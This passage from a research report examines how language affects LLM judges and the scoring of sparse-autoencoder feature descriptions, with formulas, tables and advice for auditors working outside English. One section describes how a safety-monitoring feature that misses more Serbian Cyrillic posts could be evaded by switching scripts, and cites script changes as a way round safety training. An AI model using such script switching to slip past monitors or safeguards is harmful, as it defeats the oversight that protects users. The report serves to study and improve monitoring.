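Observed agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict, averaged over all pairs of raters and all items. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if they gave verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. If half of all verdicts are "correct", chance agreement is 0.50, and an observed agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

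Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the values they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement was worst for languages with little training text. On mathematics, one model's Telugu and English verdicts had a kappa of 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use.

These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer the models judged was a correct reference answer. A good judge should therefore almost always say "correct", which makes chance agreement very high. The table shows four of the yes-or-no results. The share of "correct" verdicts and the kappa come from Fu and Liu, and the two columns between them are calculated from the formula.

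| Judge and task | "Correct" verdicts | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a text | 97.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.8% | 79.3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3, mathematics | 64.3% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 0.10 |

The average kappa of 0.3 makes the judges look less consistent than they were. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in any two languages 96 per cent of the time, yet its kappa is about a quarter of GPT-4o's on summaries, where verdicts matched across languages much less often. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, also graded mostly reference answers and saw kappa fall towards zero despite substantial agreement, which they call an artefact of the correction for chance. This artefact doesn't explain Llama's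 result on mathematics, where verdicts in two languages matched only slightly more often than random verdicts would.

### Newer judges

All five of those models are now old. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sets in which about half the answers were wrong. The two models were right 82 to 95 per cent of the time, but the reported kappas were only 0.18 to 0.44, which is too low to describe agreement on the verdicts themselves. On one task, GPT-4.1 was wrong 5.4 per cent of the time, so its verdicts in two languages could differ on at most 10.8 per cent of items on average. Kappa would then have to be at least 0.78, but the reported value is 0.29. Perhaps Fu and Lu measured agreement on whether each verdict was right, which would again make chance agreement very high. The accuracy figures are more useful than the kappas.

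Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, directly measured how language affects the accuracy of models used as judges. The test has 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response objectively follows the instruction better. Translating the pairs into Chinese changed 11 to 14 per cent of the verdicts of four inexpensive models and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. When the models compared an English answer with its own Chinese translation, they usually called it a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese more often than the English.

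The task most like feature scoring is in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a paper from Meta by Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), where a judge decides whether text written by an AI agent, such as an email, matches a known correct answer. The judge's kappa with human verdicts ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Chinese. The texts were machine translations, which may be easier to judge than what people write. Even so, these results are far better than Fu and Liu's, and suggest that a judge can be nearly as reliable in other languages as in English when the question is narrow and has a known answer.

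Caciolai and colleagues first had to rewrite the judge's prompts because all the worked examples were in English, and the judge could reject a faithful text in another language for reasons unrelated to its content. The standard prompts for feature scorers also contain only English examples, so they may have the same problem.

### Changing the language of the instructions

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing the scoring language alone. Han and Kim wrote 12 criteria for how a counsellor should behave, such as asking about a client's situation before giving advice. Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then applied them to the same Korean dialogues, with the criteria and instructions either all in Korean or all in English.

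Models from different companies agreed less when the criteria were in Korean, with an average kappa of 0.69 compared with 0.75 in English. Switching the language also changed between 8 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 21 per cent (GPT-5.4 nano) of a model's verdicts. Some of this is random variation, since GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent when given the same request three times.

Much of the gap came from how the criteria were phrased. On a set of short test dialogues, agreement on affirmative criteria was 0.83 in Korean and 0.89 in English, but agreement on negated criteria was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. One Korean criterion said that the counsellor does not finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, then ruled that this violated the criterion. Most feature descriptions are short affirmative phrases, so the scoring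 language may affect them less. It would have more effect on a label with an exception, such as "words beginning with S, except 'short'".

Han and Kim had no human verdicts to compare with, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy. Claude wrote all the criteria and translations, and no one reviewed them before the experiment. But the difference between Korean and English was larger when Han and Kim left out the Claude judges.

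Translating the instructions can also help. Mehrabi and colleagues translated them into the language of the judged text for four open models. This raised the grades from Google's Gemma 3 by an average of 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered those from Aya Expanse by 0.32. On translations into African languages, the correlation between Gemma's grades and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.46, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Poor translation of the instructions may have contributed to Aya's decline, since native speakers had checked them in only a few languages, but it can't be the whole explanation because the same instructions improved Gemma's judgements.

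In another experiment, the language of the instructions made almost no difference to the scores. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026), GPT-5 mini graded Estonian customer-support dialogues, and its scores differed by less than 0.05 between English and Estonian instructions. Individual verdicts could still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

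A judge may also give higher grades when its criteria and the text are in the same language. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that translating grading criteria into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish responses, though only in exploratory checks. Mixing languages within a prompt can also change scores substantially. In Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, judges assessed whether AI coding agents had met a list of requirements. In Hindi, they judged 42.8 per cent of requirements satisfied with a fully localised prompt and 23.2 per cent with a partly localised one. The effect of the scoring language can therefore depend on the language of the test passages, and an experiment would need to vary both to detect this.

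### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers, published up to November 2025, that used language models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither.

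Even the 23 papers that checked their judges did not always check every language. In one, a judge graded dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but the researchers compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The review also cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

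A judge's written reasons cannot replace such a check. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that judges can give reasons that fully support their verdict even when people disagree with it.

### Feature scoring has an answer key

Researchers can calculate a scorer's accuracy in Bengali without collecting human opinions, because the model's activations show whether a feature is active on a passage, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether an essay is good. Detection tests also usually contain equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so kappa would not have the problem it had with Fu and Liu's data. Yes-or-no questions also seem easier, since Fu and Liu's judges were mostly more consistent on them than on grades.

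The findings about tone, fluency and overall quality matter less for feature scoring, but a scorer still has to understand the description, read the passage and apply one to the other. It can fail at any of these steps in a language it knows poorly. Some descriptions are probably also harder to apply than others. Chung and Freienthal ranked six models by their judge's grades for the models' dialogues. The grammar rankings were similar in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, but the coherence rankings were almost unrelated between some of these languages. A scorer working in Hungarian may therefore be more reliable on a description about verb endings than on one about how an argument develops.

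The answer key also can't show whether an error came from the description or the scorer. If the scorer marks an inactive passage as active, the description may be wrong, or the scorer may have misapplied a good description.

### How scorer error hides the quality of a description

Suppose that a description gives the right answer with probability *a* when a perfect reader applies it, and that the scorer independently misapplies it with probability *e*. The scorer's answer is right if the description is right and the scorer applies it properly, or if the description is wrong and the scorer's mistake happens to cancel the error:

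measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a scorer errs 5 per cent of the time in English, a description with *a* = 0.80 has a measured accuracy of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77. If the scorer errs 20 per cent of the time in Bengali, the measured accuracy drops nine points to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68, although the description has not changed.

The same formula can be written as

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (a − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

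Scorer error therefore pulls every score towards 0.5, the score expected from guessing. This lowers the scores of good descriptions the most and makes them harder to tell from mediocre ones. Two descriptions with *a* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.70 would score 0.86 and 0.68 with the English scorer, but 0.74 and 0.62 with the Bengali one. Telling them apart with the same confidence would take nearly three times as many test passages in Bengali.

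Published error rates suggest smaller losses for widely used languages. Yin's test has objectively correct answers, so the 3 to 6 point fall in accuracy is a direct estimate of how much *e* rises in Chinese. For a description with *a* = 0.80, this would lower the measured accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. The kappas from Caciolai and colleagues, 0.886 for Turkish and 0.971 for English, would correspond to error rates of about 6 and 1.5 per cent if half the texts were correct. The same description would then score less than 3 points lower in Turkish than in English. An error rate of 20 per cent is more plausible for a small scorer or a language with little training text.

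The formula assumes the scorer is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. A lenient scorer, which accepts too many passages, distorts the result differently. Suppose a perfect reader would get 38 hits and 4 false alarms with the label "rivers flooding towns or farmland", as in the earlier example. A Bengali scorer that wrongly accepts a fifth of the passages it should reject would get about 40 hits and 13 false alarms. Recall would rise from 0.76 to 0.80, while precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. The label would look too broad, and someone might narrow it even though the scorer caused the drop in precision.

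If researchers know *e*, they can reverse the calculation:

a = 0.5 + (measured accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 2e)

A measured accuracy of 0.68 with *e* = 0.20 gives back *a* = 0.80, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of *e*. The same measurement would give *a* = 0.76 if *e* were 0.15, and 0.86 if *e* were 0.25.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The imaginary team in Dhaka that ran the whole procedure in Bengali could not tell why its score fell. To find out, it would need to vary the languages of the explanations, the test passages and the scoring independently, using the same features throughout. With English and Bengali, this gives eight combinations.

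As in the earlier comparison of labels, the describer would write a label in each language from the same evidence, and translators would translate each label into the other language. The test passages would be parallel translations, but the team would have to record the feature's activity on each version separately. A feature that is active on an English flood report may be inactive on the Bengali version, as Karne found with Serbian, and the correct answer would then differ between the two.

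To estimate *e*, the team would add a calibration set of features whose behaviour it already knows. If a feature is active on every four-digit year and nothing else, the description "four-digit years" has *a* = 1, so any wrong answer is the scorer's error. An estimate from such simple features would probably be too low for subtler descriptions. For harder cases, the team could have bilingual people sort passages by whether they fit a description, which doesn't require a real feature. The team could also edit a passage so that the correct answer is known, for instance by changing a flood to a drought. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a similar method, damaging good responses to test whether a judge detects the damage. One small model did slightly better in Hindi (0.84) than in English (0.82), but the test used only ten original responses per language.

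The bilingual checkers would also verify the translations and do the scorer's task on a sample of passages. The same people should work in both languages, because separate groups may apply different standards. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 95 per cent of French comparisons a tie on naturalness but only 2.5 per cent of Hindi ones, although the responses were generated from largely the same instructions. People may also disagree within one language, as in Chung and Freienthal's study, where three Estonian speakers reached kappas of only 0.39 on coherence and 0.32 on fluency. People should agree more about whether a passage mentions a flood, but the team would have to measure this.

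The table shows invented results for a case where translation loses nothing. Each arrow points from the measured accuracy to the estimate of *a* corrected for scorer error.

| Test passages | Scoring language | Scorer error (e) | Label written in English | Label written in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.04 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| English | Bengali | 0.15 | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
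| Bengali | English | 0.10 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.80 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.12 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.80 |

Half of the difference between the all-English score (0.81) and the all-Bengali score (0.73) comes from the scorer. A team that ran only those two versions might conclude that Bengali labels are worse. The Bengali labels work equally well on both sets of passages, while the English ones are better on English passages and worse on Bengali ones. If the corrected scores had still depended on the scoring language, the likely causes would be faulty translations or a calibration set that was too easy.

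The team should use several scorers, since translated instructions helped one of Mehrabi and colleagues' judges and hurt another. It should also repeat some requests to measure random variation. With 100 features and 100 passages in each language, each scorer would give 80,000 answers across the eight combinations. At five passages per request, that is 16,000 requests per scorer, less than a third of the number Han and Kim made.

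## Whether English-centred evaluation inflates explanation quality

A detection score usually appears next to its label with no mention of language. Someone who sees "rivers flooding towns or farmland" with a score of 0.84 will probably expect the label to work about as well on Bengali news as on English news. If it works less well, the score has given that reader too high an opinion of the label, even though the arithmetic behind it was correct. Inflation in this sense is the gap between the quality that readers take a score to show and the quality they would find across the languages in which people use the model:

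inflation = S − (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + …)

S is the quality that readers infer from the score, each Q is the label's actual quality in one language, and each w is that language's share of use. If Q_E is the quality in English, the same gap can be written as

inflation = (S − Q_E) + [w₁(Q_E − Q₁) + w₂(Q_E − Q₂) + …]

The difference S − Q_E would remain even if everyone used the model in English. Only the part in square brackets comes from language.

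No one appears to have measured that part directly, which would mean scoring the same labels on English passages and again on passages in the languages people use. The case for it is an argument from four premises:

1. Describers write labels from mostly English passages.
2. Scorers test the labels on passages from the same mix.
3. Features respond less reliably to the same content in some other languages.
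4. Readers take the score to be about the concept in the label, whatever language it appears in.

### What describers and scorers read

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives the language breakdown of the RedPajama-v2 sample that EleutherAI used to train its SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. English makes up 74.0 per cent, German 8.3, Spanish 7.2, French 6.8 and Italian 3.7. These figures add up to 100, so the sample has no documents classed as Bengali, Serbian, Arabic or Chinese.

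If a feature were active equally often in all five languages, 40 passages drawn at random would include about 30 in English, three each in German, Spanish and French, and one or two in Italian. A describer given only the passages with the strongest activations would get even fewer non-English ones if the feature responds most strongly to English.

Paulo and colleagues also trained their Llama SAEs on RedPajama-v2. They don't report the language mix of the 10 million tokens they drew from it for the describer and the scorer, so 74 per cent is only a rough guide. But because the describer's and scorer's passages came from the same sample, a language missing from the describer's evidence was also missing from the test.

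The corpus also determines which features get a score. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 per cent were never active in the 10 million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1 per cent. A feature that responds only to Bengali would probably get no score, so it could not lower the average.

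Testing on the same kind of text as the training data is normal practice. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for three Qwen3 models on a collection of educational web pages and kept a tenth of the sample for evaluation. This is a sensible way to check that an SAE works on unseen text, but it can't show what happens on a different kind of text. The paper's comparison of public SAE collections lists the training data for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the language mix behind some of the most widely used features.

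The web as a whole is less English than the RedPajama sample. English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl, and no other language exceeds about 7 per cent. According to Common Crawl, an automatic detector can name up to three languages per page, and these shares count only the first. They are also shares of pages rather than words, and developers filter web text heavily before training on it, so they are a poor guide to any particular model's training data.

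### Stable averages can hide changes in individual labels

Scores depend partly on the corpus, so its language mix could affect them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared scores on the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. For SAEs trained on the model Apertus-8B, the choice of corpus accounted for half of the variation in detection scores, while SAE design accounted for at most 11 per cent.

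On a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on each of the four corpora, although the scores of individual features changed a great deal. A team that moved from an English corpus to a multilingual one could find the same average and wrongly conclude that language made no difference.

However, these corpora were chosen to differ in type of text, not language, and much of the variation in scores was noise. Scores for the same feature agreed poorly even between two random samples from one corpus. A single low score on a Serbian sample would therefore be weak evidence that a label fails in Serbian.

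In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne used the same sentences in each language and still found more misses in Russian and Serbian than in English. This makes the miss rates better evidence that features respond differently to other languages.

There is less evidence about how readers interpret scores. Paulo and colleagues introduce scoring as a way to tell practitioners how faithful each description is to the network's behaviour, so readers may think the scores apply beyond English. Karne imagines a researcher who uses a feature labelled "deception" for monitoring and cannot tell from the label that the feature may weaken in Russian and weaken further in Serbian Cyrillic. The example shows a mistake readers could make, but no one seems to have asked auditors what they assume. Some may already take every score to apply only to English.

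### A calculation with three languages

Suppose half of a model's use is in English, 30 per cent in Russian and 20 per cent in Serbian Cyrillic. With Karne's miss rates for layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, the expected rate is

0.5 × 7.3 + 0.3 × 15.4 + 0.2 × 34.6 = 15.2 per cent

This is about twice the 7.3 per cent for English alone. If we select the features using Gemini's labels, the figures are 13.9 and 7.9 per cent. The table shows the same calculation, using Sonnet's labels, for each layer that Karne tested.

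| Layer | English only | Mixed use | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.2% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 14.4% | 5.3 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.2% | 7.9 |

In English-only tests, features at layer 53 appear twice as reliable as those at layer 16. For the mixed group of users, the two layers are almost equally reliable. An auditor who tests only in English could therefore prefer layer 53 features for an advantage that many users would not get.

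The figures are only an illustration, because the shares of use are invented. Changing them to 90 per cent English and 5 per cent for each of the other two would give a result of 9.1 per cent. The miss rates come from one model and the last token of each sentence. Karne's hand check also suggests that many misses came from an incomplete label rather than a failure to recognise the concept in Serbian. An average is also a poor guide to what any one user would face, since someone who writes only in Serbian Cyrillic would face the full 34.6 per cent.

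### Why a miss rate cannot be subtracted from a detection score

A detection score of 0.84 can't be corrected to 0.76 by subtracting the 7.9 points, because those points come from a miss rate, which involves no scorer. Detection accuracy depends on a scorer's answers to a test set designed to have half active and half inactive examples.

If the feature is inactive on a Serbian sentence, that sentence can only appear in the inactive half of the test, where it is likely to be a false alarm. How much the score falls therefore depends on how many such sentences the test includes.

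In the flood example, the scorer accepted 38 of 50 active passages and 4 of 50 inactive ones. Suppose the feature is always inactive on Bengali flood reports, and the scorer accepts 76 per cent of them, the same rate as for the active passages. Expected accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.77 if Bengali flood reports replace 10 of the 50 inactive passages, and to 0.67 if they replace 25, although the miss rate in Bengali is 100 per cent in both cases.

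### Objections to the argument

A score describes only the text it was measured on, so an English-centred score can be a good measurement even if it doesn't hold for Bengali. Applying it to Bengali is the reader's mistake, just as it would be a mistake to apply a score from web pages to legal contracts or poetry. But readers can avoid this mistake only if they know which languages the test covered, and that information is often missing. This is a reason to report the tested languages with each score.

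Karne's method of selecting features also enlarges the gap in the calculation, because requiring a feature to be active in English and Russian makes Serbian look worse than it is. But Karne treated English and Russian alike, requiring the feature to be active on one wording in each language and then testing it on another. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain why the miss rate was twice as high in Russian as in English, although the change in wording may have been larger in Russian. If features did no worse in Serbian Cyrillic than in English, the expected miss rate for the mixed group would still be 0.7 × 7.3 + 0.3 × 15.4 = 9.7 per cent. In this example, testing only in English understates the miss rate by between 2.4 and 7.9 percentage points.

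A multilingual corpus may partly solve the problem for German or French users, but a corpus that reflects the web gives rare languages almost no weight. If a test sampled English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic in proportion to their estimated shares of web pages, Serbian would barely affect the result. The expected miss rate would be 8.4 per cent, hardly more than the 7.3 per cent for English alone.

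The detection scores in 15 languages also don't refute the argument, even though descriptions of English features scored lowest. They compare different features, each selected because it responded mainly to one language. Testing for inflation would require taking a single feature whose label names a concept and checking whether its score in English holds in other languages, which high scores for German features don't show.

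### Faults that are already there in English

Some descriptions are poor in every language. Parkhamchuk and Payne manually compared the Delphi library's descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with descriptions written by a person. A description had to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, withstand attempts to break it, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 failed at least one requirement.

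Seven of the 19 explanations did not cover the feature's activity well enough. Another seven described inputs when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words for a feature that a person described in 14.

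All of these faults can be explained without a second language, so they belong to S − Q_E, not the part in square brackets. If 38 per cent of labels failed a hand check in English and 50 per cent failed the same check in Serbian, only 12 points could be due to language. An auditor who checked only in Serbian might attribute all 50 points to language.

A score alone is not enough to tell whether an explanation has such faults. Parkhamchuk and Payne also had interpretability researchers describe features using Neuronpedia, test prompts and experiments on the model's output. On the 27 features for which they could compare all the methods, the human descriptions averaged 58.0 per cent on detection, compared with 85.1 per cent for Delphi's and 80.9 per cent for those from an AI agent with similar tools.

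One feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The human description of this pattern scored 59 per cent, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human descriptions were more accurate because they covered weaker activations, which make up more than 98 per cent of all activations, but that the added qualifications caused the scorer to make errors.

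This may be too generous to the human descriptions. The researchers set the requirements themselves, and some of the human descriptions were probably hard to apply. One about grammatical words in unusual uses scored 30.5 per cent, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. Still, the "so far" example shows that a scorer can rate a label higher for leaving things out. For a careful description, S may be lower than Q_E, which would offset some of the inflation from language.

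A multilingual label such as "floods, mainly in English and Russian, less often in Serbian Cyrillic" is more informative than "floods", but the extra words could lower its score in the same way. A developer who chose labels by score would then tend to discard labels that include such limits.

### Showing the describer more languages

Karne suggests drawing the describer's passages from several languages, but has not tested this. Adding languages to the corpus may not be enough, since the descriptions in the 15-language study still mainly reflected the languages that activated each feature most strongly.

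A quota would avoid this, for instance by giving the describer the ten strongest passages from each of four languages. These could show that a feature responds to floods in English and Russian but to something else in Bengali. However, a more varied set of passages can also produce a vaguer label, as Paulo and colleagues found with their feature for food and leftovers. If the feature is inactive on Bengali flood reports, choosing different passages won't change that, though a better label could mention it.

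Changing the features themselves would require training the SAE on different text. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a mix for Gemma 2 2B that combines about 500 million tokens from English Wikipedia with articles from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages, each weighted by its number of active users. The 15-language study recommends giving every language an equal share, so that SAEs learn language-specific concepts more evenly. It is unclear how this would affect miss rates, because a feature for floods might come to cover more languages, or the SAE might learn a separate flood feature for each.

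### Reporting a score for each language

Scoring each language separately would show the difference between Q_E and the quality in each other language, which a pooled score hides. The inactive passages would need to be in the same language as the active ones, so that the scorer could not tell them apart by language alone, and some would need to contain the labelled concept. Researchers would also need to allow for differences in scorer error between languages.

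Comparing languages on individual features would require larger samples than usual. With 100 passages per language and an accuracy of about 0.80, the margin of error on the difference between two languages is about 0.11. Since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that scores change between random draws, a second English sample would be a useful baseline. If a feature's two English scores differ by 0.10, a gap of 0.10 between English and Serbian is little evidence of a language effect.

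Scoring explanations in several languages is expensive only at scale. In the 15-language study, scoring 540 features on detection and fuzzing cost about $45, or roughly 8 cents each. At that price, scores in ten languages would cost about $83 for 100 features but $830,000 for a million. Testing the features that people rely on would make more sense than testing whole dictionaries.

### Stating where a description has been tested

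*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) offers a precedent for stating which languages a description covers. It instructs an AI agent to report each feature's "language specificity", with options such as English, French or cross-lingual, along with the explanation's accuracy on real activations.

A single category such as "cross-lingual" is too coarse, however. It would fairly describe all the features in Karne's test, which were active in both English and Russian, yet at layer 53 those features missed a third of the cases in Serbian Cyrillic. Listing the result for each language tested would be more useful, and keeping that list separate from the label would stop the scorer from penalising the extra detail.

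Karne also suggests flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences. This needs no scorer, but it does need translations of many sentences about each feature's concept, which a general collection doesn't supply. At layer 53, Karne had 1,392 cases for 555 features, or about 2.5 per feature. These are enough to estimate an average, but far too few to say that a particular feature is unreliable in Serbian. With 100 sentences about floods in each language, a feature's entry could read: "rivers flooding towns or farmland; inactive on 7 of 100 English sentences, 15 of 100 Russian and 35 of 100 Serbian Cyrillic; not tested in Bengali".

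## What this means for auditors who do not work in English

An auditor who works in a language other than English can read the English descriptions, have software translate them, or have a describer write new ones in that language. Each option allows a different kind of error, which different people can notice. The choice does not change how the feature responds to non-English text, and that response can mislead an English-speaking auditor just as easily.

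### Reading, translating or rewriting the descriptions

A Serbian auditor who reads the English descriptions sees the same text that researchers scored, so there can be no translation errors, but the auditor may misread it. Many labels are only a few words long and give little context for a word like "shooting", which can refer to guns or to filming. The auditor or a colleague with good English can usually catch such a mistake by looking at the passages that activate the feature. No one seems to have measured how often second-language readers misunderstand feature descriptions. Serbian auditors also have an advantage over most English-speaking researchers, because they can read the Serbian text on which the feature might fail.

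Machine translation can turn the same ambiguity into an error that the auditor can't see. If the software translates "shooting" as *snimanje*, the Serbian word for filming, the result looks like a normal label. Translating it back, a common check, could miss the error because it may give "shooting" again. A bilingual person comparing the label with the passages would notice it.

The French translation test suggests that long explanations lose little in translation, but their whole paragraphs give a translator context for choosing the right sense of a word. Translation quality also varies between languages. In a ten-language test of AI safeguards described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin and needed extensive correction by a native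 speaker.

A description written directly in Serbian needs no translation, but the describer may summarise the evidence less well in Serbian or emphasise something else. The auditor would notice clumsy Serbian, but would discover that a fluent description was wrong only by testing it against the feature's activity. The company supplying the description may have no one who can read it.

Some tools already generate explanations in the reader's language without such a test. In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) present software that uses a language model to explain a text classifier's decisions in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew or Persian. They have not yet evaluated whether these explanations are faithful, and they warn that the text may sound authoritative even if it is unfaithful.

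An English-speaking auditor of a model used in Serbia or India may understand every feature description and still not know that a feature often fails on what users write. The users, or reviewers who read their language, are most likely to notice.

English explanations of individual decisions carry a similar risk. Banerjee and colleagues describe a bank customer who writes in Hindi that money has left their account but has not arrived. A model sometimes summarises this in English as a failed transaction, so an auditor who reads only the summary would see a routine fault instead of missing money.

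### A "violent content" feature in Serbian Cyrillic

Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* mentions "violent content" as a label that someone might rely on for monitoring. Suppose a regulator in Belgrade wants to know whether a model recognises violence in social media posts, and finds a feature with this label and a good detection score. The passages that activate it most strongly are in English and clearly violent. A translator correctly translates the label as *насилни садржај*.

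The regulator then runs 1,000 Cyrillic posts, 100 of them violent, through the model. If the feature misses as often as the average feature in Karne's test at layer 53, it will be active on about 65 of the violent posts. Suppose it is never active on the other 900. The regulator reads the 65 flagged posts, finds that every one is violent, and concludes that the feature works. This check measures only precision, so it doesn't reveal the 35 violent posts the feature missed, which lower its recall.

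Reading a large enough sample of the 935 unflagged posts would reveal the problem. A random sample of 50 would contain about two violent posts on average, but there is a one in seven chance that it would contain none. With 150 posts, that chance falls to about one in 500.

A quicker check is to convert all the posts to Latin letters and run them again. At Karne's average miss rate for Latin script, the feature would be active on about 74 of the violent posts, so at least nine would show up only in the second run. That difference would show that the feature depends on the script, and the check needs no translator, scorer or new label. But both runs could miss up to 26 of the violent posts.

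To find out why, the regulator could record the feature's activity throughout 100 violent sentences, each written in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. If the feature is active on the English version of a sentence but on neither Serbian version, the language is probably the problem. If it is inactive on the English version too, the label is too broad even in English.

These numbers are illustrative, since Karne's rates are averages and the study did not test a feature for violence. But if a monitor did work less well in Cyrillic, someone who knew this could easily exploit the gap by switching alphabets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) lists changes of script among the ways to get round a model's safety training.

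### Using English explanations to investigate replies in Russian

English explanations can still help when a problem involves another language. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to investigate this as part of Anthropic's pre-release audit.

In one case, Claude replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. They referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne", so the word doesn't seem to have caused the Russian reply.

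The researchers then searched the explanations from five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, for mentions of languages. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before Claude began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they later found such examples in the training data.

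That is good independent support for the explanations, although retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of the cause. The case also suited English explanations, because the prompts were in English and the researchers only had to spot a theme that recurred at many tokens, which is how they recommend reading an NLA's output. The case doesn't show that an NLA could accurately describe a Serbian prompt in English.

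An auditor reading the explanations in translation could probably have spotted the theme too, but searching for it would take more care. The Serbian word for "Russian" has several forms, including *ruski*, *ruskog* and *ruskom*, so a search for one would miss the others. An outside auditor without access to the training data could have reached the same hypothesis but could not have confirmed it this way.

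### Charts that garble right-to-left scripts

An explanation can also be correct but unreadable. Zia and Malik studied SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that give each word a number for how much it contributed to a classifier's decision. In Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, the numbers were correct, but the charts showed the words with their letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the letters were also not joined.

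To measure the problem, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The character error rate is the number of single-character edits needed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length, so 0 is perfect. The table compares two versions of Matplotlib, the library that draws the charts. In the workaround, which is common, the programmer joins and reorders the letters before passing them to Matplotlib.

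| Language | Old version (3.10.8), default | Old version, workaround | New version (3.11.0), default | New version, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The new version, released in June 2026, largely fixed the default. The remaining errors in Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the text-recognition software. But the update broke the workaround, because the library now reorders letters that the workaround has already reordered. A routine update could therefore make an auditor's charts unreadable without producing an error message.

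Someone who reads Urdu would notice this immediately, but an English-speaking developer might see only that the chart has labels. Zia and Malik's own software draws the words correctly with both versions, but as images, which screen readers can't read. Zia and Malik have not yet tested the software with native readers. Their results apply to charts drawn with Matplotlib, so they don't show that websites such as Neuronpedia have the same problem.

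### Which language EU authorities can demand

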